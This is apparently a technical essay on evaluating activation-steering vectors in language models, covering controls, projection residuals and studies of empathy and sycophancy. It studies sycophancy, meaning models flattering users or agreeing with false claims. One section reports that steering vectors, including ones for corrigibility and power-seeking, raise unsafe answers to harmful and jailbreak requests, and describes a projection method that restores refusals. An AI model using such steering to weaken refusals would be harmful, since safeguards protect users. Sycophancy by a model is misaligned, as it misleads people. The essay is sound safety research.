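Random directions show how much effect any push of the same size would have, which is often not zero. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the outcome under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. Testing several random directions is necessary to see how much their effects vary. Even with 20, a vector with a larger effect than all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.05.

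Equal length does not guarantee equal disruption, because a network responds more strongly along some directions than along others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match vectors by how much they change next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. For a small push of size c along a unit vector u, it is approximately

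½ c² uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the probabilities are to each direction. The strength c is adjusted for each vector until the divergence reaches a fixed value.

Luo and colleagues applied this to a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. Random directions produced 26.5 percent of its effect on average, so a residual that kept a quarter of the effect would have done no better than a typical random direction. They also measured how the effect depended on a vector's cosine with the original direction:

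| Average cosine with the original direction | Share of the original effect |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

So a residual that keeps 90 percent of the original effect could differ considerably from the original direction. The table pools several kinds of vectors and covers one behavior at one layer of one model, so other curves may look different. But if curves of this shape are common, high retention is weak evidence that the projection removed nothing important, and losing half the effect is more striking than it seems.

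A larger effect than random directions also does not show that a vector works through the concept it is named after. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models toward simple word tasks with vectors of equal length. In Llama, the vector for the correct task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, while four comparison directions had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the correct vector scored 0.54 and a random direction 0.18, but three directions with some structure of their own scored 0.61 to 0.67. The Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task if the random direction had been the only control.

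A common structured control keeps the extraction examples but randomly swaps which side of each pair counts as having the concept. The resulting directions can still resemble the original. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with it, because the differences within individual pairs lay along much the same line as the average difference. Researchers who use this control should report these cosines. Another useful control for a residual is the residual of a different concept, computed in the same way.

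### The empathy study

Ha and colleagues' study of supportive replies is one of the few that steered with both raw and residual directions. It took three components from the EPITOME framework: emotional reactions (expressions of warmth or concern), interpretations and explorations. Classifiers trained on human annotations scored each reply from 0 to 2 on every component.

The researchers worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They computed each direction as a difference in means, using the last token of 100 replies with the component and 100 without it. They did not pair the replies by post, so the two groups could differ in other ways, including in the other two components.

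They tested every fourth layer and chose layer 15, where adding each direction at strength 1 raised that direction's own score in all three models. Each figure below is the average change over 200 posts.

| Direction added | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | +0.080 | +0.100 | +0.120 |
| Explorations | +0.570 | +0.120 | +0.050 |
| Interpretations | +0.320 | +0.160 | +0.350 |

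The directions also changed one another's scores. Adding the explorations direction lowered the other two scores in every model. Subtracting it in Llama raised the interpretation score by 0.320, the same increase as from adding the interpretation direction.

The size of these effects depends on the evaluator. Ha and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same replies by the same rules. On Llama, the interpretations score rose by only 0.030 with GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.320 with the classifier. GPT-5-mini had already given the unsteered replies an average of 1.875 out of 2, which left little room for an increase. Any statement about how much of the interpretation effect survived projection therefore depends on the classifier's scores.

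### How much of the effect the removed component held

On Llama, the interpretation residual kept 86 percent of its length but only 50 percent of its effect once Ha and colleagues scaled it back to full length. The emotional reactions residual kept 95 percent of its length and had 131 percent of its original effect. The explorations residual kept 89 percent of its length and 84 percent of its effect.

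To estimate what the removed component contributed, one has to undo the rescaling. If effects are proportional to strength, the interpretation residual at its natural length would have raised the score by

0.855 × 0.160 = 0.137

The raw direction raised it by 0.320, which leaves 0.183, or 57 percent of the effect, for the removed component. That component had only 1 − 0.855² = 0.27 of the raw direction's squared length.

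| Component | Raw effect | Residual at full length | Residual at natural length | Removed share of squared length | Removed share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 9% | −25% |
| Explorations | 0.570 | 0.480 | 0.428 | 20% | 25% |
| Interpretations | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.137 | 27% | 57% |

Squared length is the right comparison because each part's share of it would equal its share of the effect if the score rose fastest exactly along v. The effect of p would then be proportional to v · p, which equals ‖p‖² because z and p are orthogonal. The result for explorations is close to this prediction, but the part removed from interpretations had about twice the expected effect.

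The 131 percent for emotional reactions is noise around a small effect. Over 200 replies, the raw direction's average change of 0.080 totals 16 points, and the residual's 0.105 totals 21. In five runs that varied the extraction examples or the random sampling of replies, the raw direction's effect ranged from 0.025 to 0.105, so the residual kept between 100 and 420 percent of it, depending on the run used for comparison. Ha and colleagues sensibly describe this effect as preserved, not enhanced.

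The 50 percent for interpretations is also uncertain. The classifier scored almost every reply 0 or 2 for interpretations, so a rise of 0.320 means about 32 more replies out of 200 counted as interpretive, and a rise of 0.160 means about 16 more. In a similar run, the 95 percent confidence interval for the raw effect extended 0.15 to either side. If the residual's effect is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about −0.05 to 0.37. Both runs used the same posts, so a paired comparison would probably give a narrower interval, but the study does not report one.

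It is also doubtful that steering effects are linear. Doubling the strength on Llama more than tripled the interpretation effect, from 0.320 to 1.080, while the effect on emotional reactions fell from 0.080 to 0.065. The 57 percent is therefore a rough estimate. Steering with the removed component alone would replace it with a measurement. If the estimate is right, the removed component, scaled to the length of the raw direction, should raise the score by about 0.35.

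The published results allow a partial check without a new experiment. The earlier breakdown of the interpretation residual implies that the removed component is −0.26 times the emotional reactions direction minus 0.43 times the explorations direction, with all directions at the same length. Ha and colleagues did steer with each of those directions in reverse, which raised the interpretation score by 0.240 and 0.320. If the three raw vectors have similar lengths, the removed component should add about

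0.26 × 0.240 + 0.43 × 0.320 = 0.20

This is close to the 0.183 above. Adding those directions lowered the interpretation score by 0.150 and 0.060, and the same calculation with those runs gives only 0.06, so the close match is partly luck. Both results suggest that the removed component raised the interpretation score by steering replies away from questions and expressions of sympathy. The study calls it the "shared component," which is misleading because it consists of the other two directions in reverse.

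### Where the change of sign comes from

Projection also changed the sign of two of the three cosines on Llama, as the earlier formula for the cosines between residuals predicts. For three directions, the formula becomes

cos(z₁, z₂) = (c₁₃c₂₃ − c₁₂) / √((1 − c₁₃²)(1 − c₂₃²))

where c₁₂ is the original cosine between directions 1 and 2, and so on. For explorations and interpretations, the numerator is 0.08 × (−0.29) + 0.45 = 0.427 and the denominator is 0.954, which gives 0.45.

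| Pair | Original cosine | Predicted after projection | Published after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions and explorations | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Emotional reactions and interpretations | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Explorations and interpretations | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The original cosines also imply residual lengths of 0.96, 0.89 and 0.86, against published values of 0.954, 0.892 and 0.855.

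Ha and colleagues attribute the change of sign to a substantial component that the three vectors share. They say projection removes different shared directions from each vector, so the residuals can rotate. They correctly add that the residuals are too long for the change to be an artifact of vanishing vectors. But their explanation suggests that the new cosines reveal an alignment that remained after the shared part was removed. The new cosines contain no such information, because they can be calculated from the original three cosines.

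### Balancing the other labels

A control experiment in the same study changes how the overlap should be understood. Replies with a high interpretation score may have contained fewer questions and less sympathy than the comparison group. To test this, Ha and colleagues rebuilt the Llama directions from matched pools, where replies with and without a component had the same combinations of scores on the other two. For comparison, they drew unmatched pools from the same candidates, with the same number of replies at each score on the target component.

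| Measurement on Llama | Unmatched pools | Matched pools |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, emotional reactions and interpretations | −0.395 | −0.124 |
| Cosine, explorations and interpretations | −0.406 | −0.137 |
| Effect of emotional reactions on its own score | +0.030 | +0.065 |
| Effect of explorations on its own score | +0.680 | +0.610 |
| Effect of interpretations on its own score | +0.290 | +0.270 |
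| Effect of explorations on emotional reactions | −0.12 | −0.05 |

Both overlaps shrank by about two thirds, while each direction still raised its own score. If the cosine between emotional reactions and explorations stayed near 0.08, projecting both out of the interpretation direction would remove about 30 percent of its squared length with unmatched pools but only about 3 percent with matched ones. So most of what the projection removed in the main experiment probably came from how the replies were chosen, not from a component the network uses for all three kinds of empathy.

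This also suggests that projection may have halved the interpretation effect by reversing the contamination, as in the earlier example of co-occurring labels, rather than by removing something essential to interpretations. The raw interpretation direction pushed away from questions and sympathy, and its residual pushed toward them. The direction from matched pools should lie between these two, and it kept 93 percent of the raw effect.

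The control can't settle this because the 95 percent interval for the change in the interpretation effect runs from −0.170 to +0.130, so matching could have removed more than half of the effect. The experiment also covers only one model and one seed, and the cosines have no confidence intervals. Results differed noticeably between the unmatched replies in the main experiment and those in the control. The cosine between emotional reactions and interpretations was −0.29 in the main experiment and −0.395 in the control, and the effect of explorations on emotional reactions was −0.225 and −0.12, respectively. The second difference is larger than the one matching produced, although the paired interval for the effect of matching (0.005 to 0.135) just excludes zero.

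Ha and colleagues conclude only that unequal labels are not necessary for steering but contribute to the coupling between components. In their main text, they still present the overlap as shared structure in the model. The remaining cosines of −0.12 and −0.14 are much further from zero than those expected of two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so some real opposition may exist. Repeating the full comparison with matched directions, several seeds and all three models would show whether that smaller overlap affects replies.

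### Removing a component that weakens safety

Other work shows that projection can remove an unwanted effect and leave the intended one nearly intact. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for ordinary behaviors can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially if the vectors overlap with the refusal direction. Projecting out that direction, however, helped only a little.

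Li and Kasneci (2026) instead learn which direction to project out. Their paper, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, is listed at the machine learning conference ICML as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*. They search for a unit vector r, project it out of the steering vector v and scale the result back to v's original length. They aim to restore refusals of harmful requests under two constraints. On prompts that bring out the target behavior, the model's output must stay close to what the original vector produced, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. The weight on each constraint rises when the current r violates it and falls otherwise.

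The tests covered vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that produced unsafe answers, averaged over the three behaviors and seven scenarios, six of which used jailbreak attacks.

| Steering | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
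| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction projected out | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction projected out | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The edited vectors had on average 105, 88 and 113 percent of the original effect on the target behavior. The improvement extended to three kinds of attack that the search had not used, so r is unlikely to merely fit the training prompts.

This is consistent with the empathy results, because the two studies choose the removed component differently. Ha and colleagues fixed their confounders in advance, which fully determines the removed component. When r is free, the possible removed components form a sphere with v as a diameter. In thousands of dimensions, that gives an optimizer plenty of room to find one that affects refusal but hardly affects the target behavior. Its success shows that such a component exists, but not that the network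 represents refusal separately from the target behavior or that projecting out a named concept would work as well.

The edit may also do more than remove a component. On both Qwen models, unsafe answers were rarer with the edited vector than with no steering, so the vector promotes refusal, which the objective allows. On Qwen2.5 7B, adding the vector reduced the success of one attack that gives the model a fictional persona by 11 percentage points, and subtracting it reduced the attack's success by 29 points, whereas an effect proportional to steering strength would have changed sign.

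The method's results depend largely on its constraints. For the corrigibility vector on Llama, the complete method raised the behavior score by 1.75 on a 10-point scale, compared with 1.68 for the original vector. Without the constraint on the target behavior, the score fell 1.34 below that of the unsteered model. Without either constraint, it fell by 4.15, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points. Li and Kasneci accordingly call the harmful component separable but "tightly entangled" with the parts that produce the intended effect.

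Removing more directions did not help either. The power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5 7B had an effect of 1.10 originally, 1.11 after projecting out one learned direction, 0.49 after two, 0.96 after four, and 0.95 after eight, so the loss does not grow steadily with the number of directions. Steering with the removed component alone would test separability directly. If the two are separable, this should increase unsafe answers without producing the target behavior.

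### Steering with the shared part alone

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) did steer with the part that two vectors share. Xu and Sun built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the average difference between activations under an instruction to apply that framework and activations under a neutral instruction. An evaluator model then scored every answer to a moral dilemma from 0 to 1 for each framework.

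Instructions in the prompt separated the frameworks well, raising the score for the requested one and lowering the score for the other, but the vectors did not. In the main experiment on three models, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors changed each score by nearly the same amount and often produced the same answer word for word. A comparison with random directions could not have revealed this, because it would only have shown whether the vectors had an effect. Xu and Sun instead compare each vector with one built in the same way for the rival framework, which they call the competing-target test.

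They wrote the vectors as s + d and s − d, where s is the shared part and d is half of their difference. The specific part d made up only 5 to 8 percent of the squared length, which implies a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between the two vectors. Projecting one out of the other would leave a residual nearly parallel to d or −d, with a cosine of about 0.97, so the results for d indicate what such a residual would do.

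At its natural length, the residual d separated the frameworks about a tenth as much as instructions did, no more than a random direction as long as the full vectors. When scaled up, it reached a quarter to four tenths of the separation from instructions before the answers deteriorated too much, while random directions of similar length reached at most an eighth. The residual is thus the better vector for choosing between the frameworks, but only if the researcher makes it much longer than it was after projection.

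The shared part aligned closely with a general instruction to apply some ethical framework. Steering with it alone also moved answers toward the Kantian framework, by a seventh to a third of the separation that instructions achieved. Random directions of the same length moved answers the same way by about a tenth of that separation, and the shared part had a clearly larger effect in only one model. The shared part is contamination for a researcher who wants Kantian reasoning in particular, because it obscures the difference between the frameworks, but it is most of what makes the vectors useful to someone who wants ethical reasoning of any kind.

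Some pairs of concepts do pass the test. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, shared much less of their direction. Each moved answers toward its own tone, and at twice their natural length they passed the competing-target test in all three models.

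## Judging claims that two concepts are independent

Researchers sometimes argue that a network handles two concepts separately by projecting concept B's direction out of concept A's and steering with the residual. If the effect survives, they infer that A does not depend on B. This inference can fail if the two directions barely overlapped, because the projection then removed almost nothing and the effect would have survived anyway.

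Directions that do not overlap can also produce the same effect. Suppose an output score rises one-for-one with the sum of an activation's first two coordinates. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, so projecting one out of the other changes nothing. Yet adding either one to the activation raises the score by 1, because each increases that sum by 1.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that readings along two orthogonal directions need not be statistically independent. For example, if every activation has length 1, a reading of 1 along one direction forces a reading of 0 along every direction orthogonal to it.

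### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with the user excessively or flatters them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether the forms of sycophancy have separate representations. In one of their prompts, the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. Answering 5 is sycophantic agreement. If the user believes the answer is 6, answering 6 is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is a remark such as "You are brilliant," whether or not the answer is right.

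To separate sycophancy from ignorance, the researchers kept only questions the model could answer when the prompt left out the user's opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next one and appear in at least 80 percent of 50 samples. Their nine datasets covered arithmetic, cities and their countries, Spanish vocabulary, comparisons of numbers and general claims.

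They varied the correctness of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently, so praise occurred equally often with true and false claims. The praise direction therefore could not pick up correctness from the sample, which could happen in the earlier example of co-occurring labels. Some responses contained a remark that only resembled praise, such as "That's a passable question," so that the direction would distinguish praise from other comments on the user. The two kinds of agreement can't vary independently, because no answer can be both.

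For each behavior, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference in means at the end of the response, then found the main direction shared by the nine datasets. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers of Qwen3-30B. They began to diverge around layer 10, reached a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, and moved somewhat closer again after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models showed the same overall pattern.

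### Steering each behavior

The researchers then steered three models with each direction and measured how often each behavior occurred. For praise, they had the models complete the phrase "you are" and used a classifier to judge the adjective. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged across layers, for the target behavior and for the other behavior that changed most.

| Model | Direction | Change in target | Largest change in another behavior |
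|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These averages include layers where steering had little effect. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement was selective at 54 percent of the layers, meaning that it changed the target behavior by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other behavior. The evidence for separation is weakest for praise in Llama, where the side effect of 7.9 points is larger than the main effect of either agreement direction in that model.

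However, this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the two kinds of agreement are independent, because a single direction for agreement in general would have produced the same pattern. Before steering, the model echoed every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered to increase sycophantic agreement and to reduce genuine agreement. Adding a general agreement direction would make the model echo more false claims, but it already echoed all the true ones. Subtracting that direction would make the model echo fewer true claims, but it already echoed almost none of the false ones.

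A harder test avoids most of this problem. On 2,451 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B endorsed a false claim in 49.8 percent of its answers and a true one in 6.2 percent before steering, so both rates had room to change.

| Steering | Change in sycophantic agreement | Change in genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Toward sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | −4.5 | −0.2 |
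| Toward genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Away from genuine agreement | −0.2 | −0.9 |

If the steered and unsteered answers were independent samples, the standard errors would be about 1.4 points for the sycophantic rate and 0.7 for the genuine rate. The 2.9-point rise in genuine agreement is about four standard errors, while adding the sycophantic direction left that rate almost unchanged. A single direction for agreement in general could not explain this difference. This small experiment is therefore better evidence than the larger effects in the main experiment that the two directions do different things.

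Results were mixed on SYCON-Bench, in which a user keeps pressing a false belief for several turns. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the two directions hardly differed in how much they increased the number of times the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

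### What survived projection

Vennemeyer and colleagues also checked whether each behavior survived the removal of the others. At a cosine of 0.07, projecting one direction out of another removes 0.07², or about 0.5 percent, of its squared length, so any effect the direction had before should remain. At a cosine of 0.99, the projection would remove 98 percent and be a severe test, but that overlap occurs in the early layers, and the steering effects only appear from about layer 20.

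In the empathy study, by contrast, the residual had only half of the original steering effect, but the directions projected out had much larger overlaps. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't show that empathy is more unified than sycophancy.

The researchers removed whole subspaces, which is a more demanding test than projecting out a single direction. Each behavior's subspace was the span of its directions, one per dataset. Before steering toward one behavior, they projected out the subspaces of the other two, which could together span up to 18 dimensions. If the target direction had a cosine of 0.07 with each of 18 orthogonal directions, this would remove 9 percent of its squared length. With cosines of 0.2, it would remove 72 percent. Steering remained selective afterward, but how impressive this is depends on how much of each target direction was left.

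They also removed each subspace from the activations and measured how well the original directions still detected the behaviors. Removing the sycophantic-agreement subspace reduced detection of sycophantic agreement to chance (AUROC 0.44 to 0.55), which was guaranteed because the scoring direction lies in that subspace. Removing the genuine-agreement subspace weakened detection only in the early layers, and removing the praise subspace had no effect. Removing a subspace from the activations gives the same scores as removing it from the scoring direction, so the test shows only that what remains of the direction can still detect the behavior.

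### Two signals that give nearly orthogonal directions

A cosine near zero does not mean that the two kinds of agreement have nothing in common. Suppose the network has one signal g for agreeing with the user and another signal t for giving a true answer, in orthogonal directions:

| Response | Activation |
|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | g + t |
| Sycophantic agreement | g |
| Correct disagreement | t |
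| Incorrect disagreement | 0 |

If the four responses are equally common, subtracting the mean of the other three from each kind of agreement gives

v_sycophantic = ⅔(g − t)

v_genuine = ⅔(g + t)

The cosine between these directions is

(‖g‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖t‖²)

The cosine is 0.99 when t is 7 percent as long as g, and 0.07 when t is 93 percent as long. A growing truth signal could therefore explain the whole change between the early layers and layer 25, with no change in the agreement signal. At layer 25, g would still make up more than half of the squared length of each direction, and projecting one direction out of the other would leave most of g in place.

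This network would also reproduce the selective steering on TruthfulQA. Adding g − t pushes the model toward agreement and away from the truth. Both pushes favor echoing the user when the claim is false, but they oppose each other when it is true. Adding g + t pushes the model toward both agreement and the truth, so the pushes align on true claims and conflict on false ones.

By contrast, a network with a separate, orthogonal signal for each kind of agreement and no truth signal would give a cosine of −0.6 if the signals were equally long. The cosine is negative because the examples subtracted to find each direction include the other kind of agreement. A measured cosine of 0.07 therefore suggests some overlap between the underlying signals, at least under these simple assumptions.

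The subspaces from nine datasets provide some evidence against the two-signal account if both signals point the same way in every dataset. Suppose the truth signal is half as strong in one dataset as in another, so that the genuine-agreement directions are g + t and g + 0.5t. Their span contains both g and t, so it also contains the sycophantic direction, g − t. Removing that span would delete the sycophantic direction completely, but in the experiment that direction still worked. The two-signal account could still hold if the datasets share an agreement signal but the truth signal points in different directions for, say, arithmetic and geography.

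Comparing the four group means could help settle the question. In the two-signal network, the means for genuine and sycophantic agreement differ by t, and so do the means for correct and incorrect disagreement. If a network has an additional signal for sycophantic agreement, those two differences will not match.

### Selective steering without separate directions

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, also studied two kinds of agreement but steered with only one direction. Llama 3 8B played a friend in a casual chat and said whether it agreed with a statement and, in separate trials, with its opposite. On seven of 25 topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets, the model agreed with each side more than 60 percent of the time. Buchan counted these topics as sycophantic. Six other topics, such as whether the Earth is round, had a clearly correct side.

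The steering vector was the mean layer 8 activation before disagreeing answers minus the mean before agreeing ones. Without steering, the model agreed with 93.2 percent of the sycophantic statements and 95.7 percent of the correct factual ones. Steering reduced sycophantic agreement by 88.9 percent and factual agreement by only 14.3 percent. On a subset of the statements, a random direction produced a gap of 7.3 points between the two reductions, compared with 74.6 for the steering vector.

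Buchan then looked for a geometric explanation, using the main components of the activations to define one subspace for sycophantic agreement and another for factual agreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the two subspaces was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for subspaces from random divisions of the same activations. But the steering direction did not lie more in the sycophantic subspace than in the factual one. With ten components per subspace, the sycophantic subspace contained 31 percent of the direction's squared length and the factual subspace contained 33 percent. The ratio of the sycophantic share to the factual share stayed between 0.90 and 0.97 with 5 to 20 components.

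Geometry therefore did not explain why the steering was selective. Such a subspace shows where the activations vary, not how strongly later layers respond when the activations are shifted. The difference between the subspaces is also hard to interpret, because the sycophantic statements were mostly about topics such as pets and drinks, while the factual ones were about science and history. The random divisions mixed these topics. Dividing the activations by topic within each kind of agreement would be a fairer comparison.

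A single mechanism could explain the selectivity if the model agrees less firmly with sycophantic statements than with factual ones. This difference is hard to see when both agreement rates are near 100 percent. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are 3 for a sycophantic statement and 8 for a factual one, giving agreement rates of 95 and 99.97 percent. A vector that lowers both log-odds by 5 would reduce the rates to 12 and 95 percent. Buchan similarly suggests that steering may most affect the topics on which the model's agreement is shallow. Measuring the log-odds before and after steering would test this explanation.

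The selectivity also depended on the prompt. At half the strength, the same vector lowered factual agreement from 100 to 97 percent in the casual chat, but from 100 to 70 percent when the prompt gave the model no role. Each percentage comes from about 30 answers, so the sizes of the drops are rough, but a vector that barely changes factual agreement in one setting can still reduce it substantially in another.

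Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found the reverse combination, in which features that looked separate had overlapping effects when used for steering. They generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, on the activations of two small models. Most features responded to only one concept, but steering with a concept's best feature often changed several other concepts too. According to probes at the models' last layer, the effect on the target concept averaged only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on the others.

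The features did not interact, however. Steering with two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). Additivity does not imply independence. If one feature raises sentiment by 1 and formality by 0.5, and another does the opposite, their effects can still add up perfectly even though each feature changes both concepts.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that produce code

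The most extreme case of orthogonal vectors that share an effect comes from a forum post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024). G-W started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python when added at layer 8, then optimized another vector, orthogonal to the first, to produce similar activations at layer 16. G-W repeated this many times, keeping each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Roughly the first 800 vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python.

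Projecting any of these vectors out of another removes nothing, so they all pass the projection test. If passing the test meant that two vectors corresponded to separate mechanisms, the model would have 800 independent mechanisms for writing code.

One proposed explanation is that each vector contains a little of a single true code direction d, plus a lot of material that hardly matters. This runs into a limit. For any set of orthogonal vectors, the squared cosines with d sum to at most 1:

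cos²(v₁, d) + cos²(v₂, d) + … ≤ 1

A vector with a cosine of 0.3 with d takes up 0.09 of this total, so at most 11 vectors can have a cosine that large. If 800 vectors share the total equally, each can have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A random vector in the model's 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±0.022 with d, which is not much smaller.

The vectors' lengths make the explanation somewhat more plausible. In a linear network, steering depends on the dot product with d, so a longer vector can make up for a small cosine. The original vector had length 7, and the later ones had length about 20. At length 20, a cosine of 0.035 gives a dot product of 0.7, the same as a cosine of 0.1 at length 7. When Jacob G-W shortened some of the later vectors to length 7, they no longer produced code.

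The results of averaging the vectors also fit this account. The average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has a length of only 4.5, and it did not produce code. Averages of the coding vectors did produce code when scaled back up. If the vectors share a component along d, averaging preserves that component while shrinking the unrelated parts.

But the account makes a prediction that seems too strong. If a dot product of 0.7 with d is enough to produce code, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also produce it, because that many would have a large enough component along d by chance. Adding a few hundred random vectors of this length would be an easy way to test this.

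The alternative is that later layers turn different pushes into the same result. For a very small push on one prompt, any output score has a single direction of steepest increase, and only the component along it matters. Long vectors can move the activation so far that this no longer holds. Layers 9 to 16 can then transform the pushes so that orthogonal vectors at layer 8 lead to similar activations at layer 16, which is what the optimizer searched for. Different coding vectors did produce layer 16 activations that pointed in similar directions, whereas randomly initialized vectors did not. Both explanations may be partly right, and neither requires more than one mechanism for writing code.

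Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a more general argument. For small pushes, the change in a model's output scores is approximately Jv, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each score to each coordinate of the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then

J(v + n) = Jv

and nobody can distinguish v from v + n by their outputs. The argument is correct wherever such an n exists, but it must have no effect on all the prompts of interest.

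Their experiments provide weaker support. For five traits in two models, they compared a difference in means with the main direction of variation in the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifiers rated the texts produced with the two vectors nearly alike. Similar ratings could also mean that neither vector changed the trait much. In another test, they added a random orthogonal vector as long as v. This moved the scores for the next word 54 to 105 percent as far as v had, so the random vectors affected the output. The classifiers did not capture most of that change because they measured only one trait.

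### When to call two concepts separate, shared or undetermined

To show that two concepts are separate, a researcher needs examples in which they vary independently and outputs that have room to both rise and fall. Steering with each direction should change its own output and leave the other nearly unchanged, at several strengths and on more than one kind of prompt. The researcher should decide in advance how large a change counts as "nearly unchanged", and the whole confidence interval should fall within that limit. Even if none of 200 answers changes, the true rate of change could be as high as 1.5 percent. If a direction still has its effect after the other is projected out, that strengthens the case only if the projection removed a substantial part of it, so the researcher should report how much of its length remained alongside the steering effect. The conclusion applies only to the layers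 and outputs tested.

By this standard, Vennemeyer and colleagues have good evidence that praise is separate from both kinds of agreement in the later layers of the Qwen models. Their design varied praise independently of correctness, and steering praise or agreement mainly changed the behavior being steered. Praise steering had a larger side effect in Llama, so the claim should be more cautious there.

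Calling two concepts shared also requires positive evidence. A low steering effect after projection is not enough, because contamination or a reversed confounder can cause it. The researcher should find a component, at the same layer or a later one, that changes both outputs when added and weakens both steering effects when removed. This result should hold for directions computed from balanced examples, and removing an unrelated component with equal influence should not weaken both effects. For the coding vectors, the researcher could start with the similar activations at layer 16. If removing what those activations have in common stopped all the vectors from producing code, that would show that the vectors share a route even though they are orthogonal at layer 8.

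Many comparisons will remain undetermined. A comparison is undetermined when an output starts at its floor or ceiling, when the two concepts never vary independently, or when the residual does no better than random directions. It is also undetermined when the two directions are nearly orthogonal but nobody has used them for steering.

Sycophantic and genuine agreement fall partly into this group. The TruthfulQA results show that their directions have different effects, so a single agreement direction does not fully explain both behaviors. It is still unknown whether both also depend on a common agreement signal. Buchan's results do not settle this, because one vector reduced both kinds of agreement, but by very different amounts.
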